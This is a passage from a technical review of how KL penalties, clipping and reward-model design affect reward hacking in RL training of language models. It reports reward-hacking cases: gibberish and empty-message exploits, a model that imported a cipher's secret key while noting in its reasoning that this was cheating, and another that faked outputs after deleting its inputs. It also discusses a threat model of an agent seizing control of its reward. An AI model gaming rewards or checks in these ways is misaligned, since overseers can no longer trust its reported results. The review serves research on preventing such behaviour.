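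Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but could still have been light-tailed. The Llama responses are the more relevant test, because nobody uses random text as a reference policy.

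These 16,000 samples would have revealed a power law like the one in the example, because the largest error would usually have exceeded 100, against an average of 2. They could not reveal a group of absurdly overrated responses that the reference policy produces one time in a million, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses. After the KL penalty, the sequence would beat an average response only if $\beta$ were below about 0.002. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001, which is below that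 threshold, as a commonly used value, although the comparison depends on how developers scale the reward.

Later measurements mostly agree for ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, gave to a small model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. In all nine additional cases it sampled, the top fifth of the scores fit the tail of a normal distribution.

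The top fifth is still far from the extremes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained models without a KL penalty to produce gibberish that averaged up to 43.78 on the same reward model, compared with 17.48 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. A penalty might have prevented this. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 26 points offsets the penalty for raising a response's log-probability by 263 nats, and long gibberish could easily require a larger increase than that under a reference trained on ordinary text. But the gibberish was repetitive, and after a few repetitions a language model assigns high probability to more of them, so they add little to the penalty.

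The tests themselves are also open to doubt. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. The word "heavy" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report in *Best-of-Tails* that reward tails range from light to heavy depending on the prompt, but their scores lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their result doesn't apply to the unlimited errors in Kwa and colleagues' proof.

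### Whether training would find these policies

Developers can remove the problem by bounding the reward. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average score to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the policy in the example, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, could gain at most about 0.2 points instead of 20. A pass-or-fail test is already bounded. Kwa and colleagues accept this remedy but note a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a clipped profit has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

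Even without a bound, the proof shows only that bad policies exist. A commenter on the forum post objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses in order to learn them, and that developers would notice such outliers. The example supports this objection, because the policy at the start of training would produce an error above 1,000 about once per million responses and an error above a million about once per trillion. At these rates, a run of two million episodes, the length Ziegler and colleagues used, would almost certainly include no error above a million, so the policies in the proof with the smallest KL divergence are also the hardest to find. The post was revised to say that detecting such a policy could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". The stated main concern was future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect.

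Some algorithms also limit the effect of an outlier as a side effect. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response can then have an advantage above about 2.65, whether its score is 1,000 or a million. The exploit still gets the largest possible advantage, but its influence on the update doesn't grow in proportion to its score.

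Kwa and colleagues' strongest argument for expecting trouble applies when training has a KL limit, or when developers adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe each hack is. Once the policy has used its whole KL budget, it can raise the proxy reward further by making the hacks more severe while hacking less often or letting quality decline. When the proxy reward is already large, letting quality decline lowers the proxy reward less than hacking less often does. The argument is informal, and they do not train a policy to test it.

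Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerates the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and $\beta = 1$, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true reward. They compared a KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL but whose higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. True reward rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew under the KL penalty, but usually rose and then leveled off under the Rényi penalties.

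These runs are evidence that heavy tails make over-optimization worse under a KL penalty, but the failure differs somewhat from the one in the proof. In the proof, proxy reward becomes enormous while the divergence approaches zero, whereas in these runs the damage came as the divergence increased. The comparison also favors the Rényi penalties, because a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty.

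### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Bounding the reward does not resolve the problem Cohen and colleagues raise, since their proof already assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1. Their concern is that the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and developers trust the people more than the imitation. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, without any guarantee that the policy is close to the people.

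Cohen and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose a trusted person always chooses tails, and an imitator has learned to choose heads 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes chooses heads and the person never does. Even a policy that always chooses heads has a divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator.

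The problem comes from the direction in which KL divergence is measured. Imitation training averages over what people do, so it barely penalizes the reference model for giving a little probability to things they don't do. The KL penalty averages over what the policy does, so the policy can do only those things and still have a small KL divergence from the reference model.

### Simple behavior in a new situation

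An imitator is right to have leftover probability, since it can't be sure what a person would do in situations its data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler programs count for more, and Bayes' theorem then adjusts the weights as data arrive.

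Suppose some event has never happened in the data. For every program that predicts the person's behavior, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then takes actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. If the added instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the modified program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. No amount of data can have changed that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far.

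When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ to near-maximal reward-seeking. A policy that behaves this way from then on has a total divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta\log 2$ nats, however long it acts. If the instructions take 200 bits, that is 139 nats. The instructions need enough bits to describe the event and the reward, plus a constant number for a search procedure and a few other lines of code. The number of bits does not depend on how the people in the data behaved, and they may never have acted that way in any circumstances.

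More data helps very little. It can only add examples of the simplest events that were previously unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

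This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward involves something bad and the agent is capable enough to find a strategy that achieves it. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of how its reward is determined. The danger also depends on the length of the task. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-time divergence of 139 nats takes about 14 points off the reward. That outweighs the few points a chatbot gets for one answer, but an agent that collects reward over thousands of steps could easily make up the loss. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence over an episode rather than divergence per token.

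They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Suppose developers instead limit total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. The optimal policy then raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference policy is the trusted person's own. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

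### A teacher that stops talking

No language model is a Solomonoff inductor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model then close to the state of the art. The policy wrote the teacher's side of a conversation. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's side and also served as the reference policy. For each student reply, the policy earned a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

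They first tried an ordinary penalty, but could not find a value of $\beta$ that worked. Either the policy found a high-reward strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They instead built the policy so that its divergence over an episode could not exceed a set budget, which they raised gradually to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three policies with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward than the others.

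The policies, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student often sent an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policies also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages. After a few rounds of silence, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for the policies to change the spacing or make sure that the student stayed silent, but they used most of the allowed divergence on the same strategy and had moderate success.

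GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. When the researchers lengthened the episodes but kept the same KL budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

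A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to do something in every episode that the reference does in only one of every 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real conversations than from the model that imitates them, as the coin example suggests. But they guessed this about the training data and did not measure it. The experiment is also small, with one opening transcript and six policies.

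The experiment confirms that a language model leaves enough probability on a simple pattern unlike human behavior for reinforcement learning to exploit it with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test the most worrying step of the proof, that maximizing reward is itself simple enough to require only a small divergence. Cohen and colleagues point out that silence happens to earn a high reward but is simple for other reasons. The experiment also didn't involve an unprecedented event.

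The argument applies only partly to current models. Developers often fine-tune the reference on chosen demonstrations before reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues did in their heavy-tail experiments, so the reference no longer simply predicts web text. This fine-tuning is still imitation, however, and uses the same direction of KL as pretraining. It should make many unwanted behaviors rarer, but it gives no reason to think that simple ones become impossible in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

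### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a more cautious imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed it for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and give action B the rest. The imitator assigns 0.80 to A and 0.05 to B. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it asks the person what to do.

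If one of the plausible models is exactly right about the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Limiting the first therefore limits the second, which is the guarantee missing in the coin example. If one of the plausible models always chooses tails, the imitator gives heads a probability of zero, and any policy that could choose heads has an infinite divergence from the imitator. The policy must also be able to ask for help, as the imitator can, because otherwise there may be no policy close to the imitator.

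The drawback is how often the imitator asks for help. The 2022 paper proves that the probability of asking goes to zero over time, but the guarantee is loose because it requires only that the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. A probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ would satisfy it and still lead to more than 6,000 questions in the first million steps. In a toy example with about half a million possible models of the person, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Five-eighths of those steps required no decision, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that did. Developers also have to decide how unlikely a model must be before they exclude it from the set. To be 99% sure of keeping the correct model, they need a cutoff below 1% of its initial weight, which they can only estimate.

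Nobody can yet build this for a language model. The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues say new ideas may be needed to approximate it. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step in that direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out a plausible model that matters. They also expect the method to limit a system that could outperform people, since it rules out strategies that no person would use. The method protects only against things the demonstrators never do, so its guarantee is weak if the demonstrators are everyone who has written on the web.

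Developers can already apply similar caution to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, then trained policies on it with PPO. Policies trained on the original reward model were vulnerable to reward hacking without a KL penalty. The policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty than with it.

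## Whether clipping alone is enough

Many developers now train without the KL penalty. They rely instead on clipping, on responses sampled from the current policy or a very recent one, and on rewards that are harder to exploit. Whether dropping the penalty weakens their protection against reward hacking depends on what clipping does when the reward is wrong.

### Recipes without a penalty

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University gave an influential reason for dropping the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They argue that RLHF aims to align a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to reason at length has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. This argument doesn't address whether clipping can replace the penalty. To prevent reward hacking, they replaced the learned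 reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They also rewrote problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can easily check.

DAPO's model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while ordinary GRPO reached 30%. The researchers attribute the improvement to five changes, which don't include removing the penalty. The result shows that a recipe without a penalty can work well on mathematics, but not that removing the penalty helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, also drops the penalty, following DAPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy trained without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

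Lambert's more recent examples include GLM-5, an open-weight model whose developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, which use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also shows a GRPO run on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, without the penalty ($\beta = 0$). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy pattern, but the reward in the plot is the verifier's score, not an independent measure of quality.

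Other developers keep the penalty, which is still standard in RLHF. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the software behind the OLMo run, includes a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, although individual runs can set $\beta$ to zero.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty, using models with 2 to 27 billion parameters that learned to carry out tasks at a computer's command line. According to Lambert, a co-author, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it ($\beta = 0$). A collapse here means that training breaks down, which is different from reward hacking. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. They became more stable when the researchers computed the model's last layer at higher precision, sampled more responses per task and made the simulated computers more reliable. The lower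 reward is hard to interpret, because a KL penalty lowers proxy reward by design, whether that reward comes from real skill or from exploits.

Like the DAPO researchers, Ivison and colleagues worked on the reward. A language model reviewed their 14,601 tasks and judged that 76.4% had checking programs that would accept incomplete work. Training on repaired tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the model had fewer shortcuts to learn.

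A light check of the final 9-billion-parameter model still found two clear hacks. In one task, the model was supposed to break a cipher by analyzing its output, but it imported the secret key from the cipher's code. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The paper has no model trained with a KL penalty for comparison, so these cases don't show whether a penalty would have helped.

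### How clipping treats one token

Let $w$ be a token's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Let $A$ be the token's advantage. PPO and GRPO maximize the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

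If the advantage is positive, training pushes the token's probability up. The objective rises with $w$ until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. Its gradient is then zero, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is negative, training pushes the token's probability down, and the objective becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

| Advantage | Ratio $w$ | Objective | Effect of this token on the next step |
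|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Raises its probability |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises its probability |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | None |

The first and fourth rows show why the formula takes a minimum. In both, the ratio is outside the range, but in the opposite direction from the change the advantage favors. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient in these cases, so training can still correct a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. Clipping only stops updates that would push the ratio further outside the range.

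The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO found that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raised the limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 because the tighter limit held back unlikely tokens that might lead to better reasoning. But the tighter limit would also slow the growth of a rare exploit, since clipping applies to both kinds of token in the same way.

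### A limit on speed

Each new batch comes from the latest policy, so every ratio starts again at 1. Suppose an exploit consists of a single token with a probability of 0.001, and training raises this probability by the full 20% with every batch. After $n$ batches it is $0.001 \times 1.2^n$, which reaches 1 when

$$n = \frac{\log 1000}{\log 1.2} = 37.9.$$

The exploit can therefore take over in about 38 batches, or 28 with DAPO's upper limit, without its ratio leaving the permitted range. For comparison, TMax runs last 500 steps.

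The KL penalty depends on the total change from the reference policy. A policy that always gives this exploit has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, however slowly it got there. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.69 points of reward, and it applies to every later batch too. If the exploit adds less reward than that, the penalty makes the objective favor the starting policy over one that always gives the exploit, which clipping does not do.

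An exploit that spans many tokens can grow even faster, because clipping applies to each token separately. If one batch makes each of a response's 30 tokens 20% more probable, the whole response becomes about 237 times more probable.

Even within one batch, clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy can move. Developers often divide a batch into parts and take several gradient steps. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping removes nothing, however large the step is. If that step raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, its ratio is already 5. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping then removes its gradient from later steps, but doesn't bring its probability back down. Updates for other tokens can also keep changing that probability, because all tokens share the same weights.

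Clipping has no effect if developers take only one gradient step per batch and the policy being trained is exactly the same as the one that generated the batch. DAPO used 16 steps per batch, so clipping mattered in its runs. Clipping can also matter with a single step if the responses come from a slightly older policy, or if the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Both happen in TMax training, where generation can run up to four steps behind training.

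### Clipping when the reward is wrong

*ODIN* (2024), a study of length hacking by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, includes an early side-by-side test of clipping and the KL penalty. In length hacking, a policy earns more reward by writing longer responses that are no better. The researchers trained policies at many settings and plotted each one's average response length against its win score, which is 50 when the policy wins and loses equally often against the starting model. They compared the best win scores at each length because judges also tend to favor long answers.

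Tighter clipping raised this frontier by about 2.5 points, or 2.5 more net wins per 100 comparisons. A larger $\beta$ kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered its win score. So clipping worked better than the penalty in these sweeps. Both effects became less clear when the researchers also capped the reward model's scores.

Some of the benefit of tighter clipping may come from limiting the damage caused by reusing each batch for many gradient steps. In another sweep, the researchers varied the number of steps per batch, expecting responses from an older policy to reduce hacking. Instead, more steps made long responses more likely. With one step per batch, where clipping does nothing, win scores at around the starting model's length were better than with many steps. The largest improvement came from changing the reward. The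 researchers trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then used only the quality output in reinforcement learning.

More recent runs also show over-optimization with clipping on and the penalty off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's score from the held-out reward model peaked at a KL divergence of 39 nats. By then the proxy score had risen more than twice as much, and the gap between the two scores had been widening as the divergence grew. PPO followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues' earlier PPO runs without the penalty also over-optimized, although the researchers thought PPO's implicit penalty slowed the drift.

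Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically why clipping doesn't change the outcome. They consider a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, and let $J$ be the probability that the checker passes a right answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. When training steps are small, GRPO with a simplified KL penalty changes $p$ at the rate

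$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J\,C}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 \;-\; \beta\,p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's share of wrong answers, and $C$ is a positive number that depends on how varied the answers are. The first term is the effect of the reward, and the second is the penalty's pull toward the reference policy.

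Clipping does not appear in the equation. A step of size $\eta$ changes each ratio by an amount proportional to $\eta$, so if $\eta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, almost every ratio stays inside the range and is left unclipped. The effect of clipping on the change in $p$ is then at most proportional to $\eta^2$, which becomes negligible next to the first term as steps shrink.

If $J$ is negative, the checker is misleading on balance. Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers rises to 1. With any positive $\beta$, it settles between the reference's share and 1, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference's. The penalty therefore limits the damage but doesn't bring the share of wrong answers below the reference's. If $J$ is positive, the penalty hurts, because it stops the share of wrong answers from falling to zero.

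Rad and colleagues used GRPO with clipping but no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$) to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. In some runs, they deliberately corrupted the test results. With accurate results, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from about 13% to 21%. When the checker passed 60% of wrong programs and only 50% of right ones, this share fell to 0.16% despite clipping. Because no run used a penalty, the experiment doesn't test the prediction that a penalty would have stopped the decline partway.

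### Keeping training from breaking down

The best evidence for what clipping prevents comes from experiments in which no policy could hack the reward. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), but decided every reward by a coin flip, so every response had the same expected reward.

Earlier researchers had reported that random rewards sometimes improve a model's mathematics, but Chen and colleagues found that clipping does not explain the improvement. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point, and scores often improved without it and could decline with it. Some earlier researchers had attributed the improvement to clipping because the usual range allows larger absolute increases in probability for tokens that are already likely, which might strengthen answers the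 model already favors.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the runs, because random rewards push in no consistent direction, and a much smaller push that was always in the same direction could still add up.

Training without clipping eventually failed for another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping regularizes training by keeping single updates from becoming large enough to destabilize it. No response in these runs could exploit the reward, so the failure was not reward hacking, and preventing it is not the same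 as protecting against hacking.

Developers of AI agents now worry mainly about this kind of failure. Lambert reports that TMax training was stable on tasks with fewer than five turns and became less stable on tasks with more than ten. Long tasks give the policy being trained more chances to differ from the one that generated the data.

The ratio is a poor measure of that difference for rare tokens. If two programs compute a token's probability as 0.000001 and 0.000003, the ratio is 3, although the policies are practically identical at that point. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which therefore replaces the ratio test. DPPO ignores a token if the update would move the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities already exceeds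 a threshold $\delta$.

TMax uses a simple version in which the divergence is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, with $\delta = 0.1$. Under this rule, a token's probability can double from 0.001 to 0.002, whereas ordinary clipping would stop it at 0.0012. A fall from 0.9 to 0.73 exceeds the threshold, although its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual clipping range. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this as correcting a bias in ratio clipping, which restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. Like clipping, DPPO acts only after a token has left the permitted region.

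Ivison and colleagues found DPPO more stable than GRPO in early tests, and Lambert says that the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes use masks with a similar purpose. For a rare exploit, however, DPPO is a looser limit than clipping. The probability of the single-token exploit in the earlier example could rise by 0.1 with each batch, going from 0.001 to near certainty in about 10 batches instead of the 38 needed under clipping. Such a limit makes sense for keeping updates reliable, because a rare token that becomes somewhat more common hardly changes the distribution, but it would make little sense for preventing reward hacking.

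### Staying close without a penalty

Perhaps the best argument for dropping the penalty is that reinforcement learning already tends to keep the policy near the starting model. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who find that training on a policy's own samples is "inherently biased toward solutions that remain closer to the original policy" in KL divergence. This is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the policy already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's responses has no such bias.

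Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting, the loss of older skills when a model learns a new task. They found that the KL divergence measured on the new task predicts forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In their comparisons, using the policy's own samples accounts for all of reinforcement learning's advantage. Lambert also cites a visual navigation experiment in which researchers trained a model and then changed how directions were given. Accuracy under the new rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

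These results are a good reason to think that developers don't need a penalty to preserve old skills, but they are much less informative about reward hacking. The bias favors the nearest policy among those with a high proxy reward. This helps if an honest solution and an exploit both earn a high reward and the honest one is closer. But if only exploits reach the highest scores, the bias favors the nearest exploit. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized policy learned from its own samples throughout and still ended up writing gibberish.

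The divergence that predicts forgetting also runs in the opposite direction from the penalty. It averages over the original policy's responses, so it rises when the model stops giving responses it used to give. Suppose the original policy produces an exploit with a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy produces it half the time but keeps its other responses in the same relative proportions. The divergence that predicts forgetting is then only about 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 nats in the direction the penalty uses. A model can therefore retain nearly all its earlier abilities and still hack the reward in half its responses.

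Training on the policy's own samples also doesn't always preserve the balance among responses that earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO without a penalty, the most common way of earning the reward eventually displaces the others. In the earlier coding example, 20% of programs are honest solutions and 5% are hacks that also pass the tests. If the honest programs are divided equally among ten approaches, each with a probability of 2%, and the hacks all work the same way, then the hack is the most common single approach and takes over in this model. The best policy under a KL penalty would keep the four-to-one ratio of honest programs to hacks. Clipping does nothing to preserve that ratio, although even penalized training can miss its optimum. Real networks share weights between approaches, so they may behave differently from the model.

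Clipping and its successors protect training from oversized updates, unreliable ratios and some of the harm from reusing old batches. They don't prevent a policy from gradually learning an exploit, and they may give no warning of one. If an exploit's probability grows by 5% with each batch, it can rise from 0.001 to near certainty in 142 batches without ever triggering clipping. Developers who set $\beta$ to zero can still log the KL divergence from the starting model, as in the OLMo run. The divergence would rise as a formerly rare exploit took over, but it would rise much less if the starting model already used the exploit often.

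## Whether the penalty improves true quality or only slows training

If the KL penalty only slows training, runs with different values of $\beta$ should follow the same curve of true reward against KL divergence, as they did in Gao and colleagues' sweep. An unpenalized run stopped at its best checkpoint should then be as good as the best penalized run, because both have the same peak. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 conflict. In one, the penalty seems to have raised the peak true reward, while in another it didn't even slow training.

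### Hacking at every penalty strength

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as their gold standard. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores. They then trained policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using these models as judges, with clipping on and no early stopping. When a judge scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually received its maximum score of 9, but their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it.

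Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would prevent reward hacking by training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind, with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked the judge in a similar way at every setting. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, but it makes the penalty look less useful. In Gao and colleagues' sweep, a strong penalty made the run settle at a small divergence, which should at least prevent the later part of any decline in true quality.

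The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. Liu and colleagues describe these runs by penalty strength, not by the divergence each reached, so the result doesn't show whether the runs lie on one curve. They also write that policies earned high scores from the training judge when $\beta$ was "larger than 0.01". A stronger penalty should lower those scores, so they may have meant "smaller". If so, the strongest penalties did hold the proxy reward down, but true reward still suffered.

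One possible reason for the failure is that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes $\beta = 0.1$ a weaker penalty than it looks. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses use an exploit that scores $g$ points more than the rest. The standard deviation is then $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so after normalization the exploit's lead is

$$\frac{g}{g\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \ge 2,$$

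however small $g$ is. The penalty stops the exploit from spreading once $\beta$ times the rise in its log-odds equals this lead. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds must therefore rise by at least 20 nats first. An exploit that training has discovered will end up in more than half of all responses unless the reference gives it less than about once in 500 million. Without the normalization, the same $\beta$ would stop an exploit worth half a point after a rise of 5 nats.

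### Higher peaks with early stopping

The best evidence that the penalty does more than slow training comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch, Ishida and Sugiyama. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations to get the reference policy, sampled pairs of responses from it, and had GPT-4.1 Nano choose the better one. A reward model trained on those choices then supplied the proxy reward. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, and they applied early stopping based on win rates during training. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final win rates, in percent, against the dataset's own responses:

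| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The penalty added 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points. Because the unpenalized runs also had early stopping, the brake account predicts no difference.

Tuning explains at most part of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for the two smaller models and reported the best, whereas a run without a penalty has no $\beta$ to tune. If the five results differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best would add 2.3 points on average. For the 3-billion-parameter model they tried only two values, so picking the better one would add about 1.1 points under the same assumption, well short of the 8.6-point gap.

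Variation between runs is a more serious concern. In three runs of the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a new reference policy and reward model, the KL-penalized policies won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons. The table shows the middle result. The 13.4-point range is more than twice the penalty's apparent benefit.

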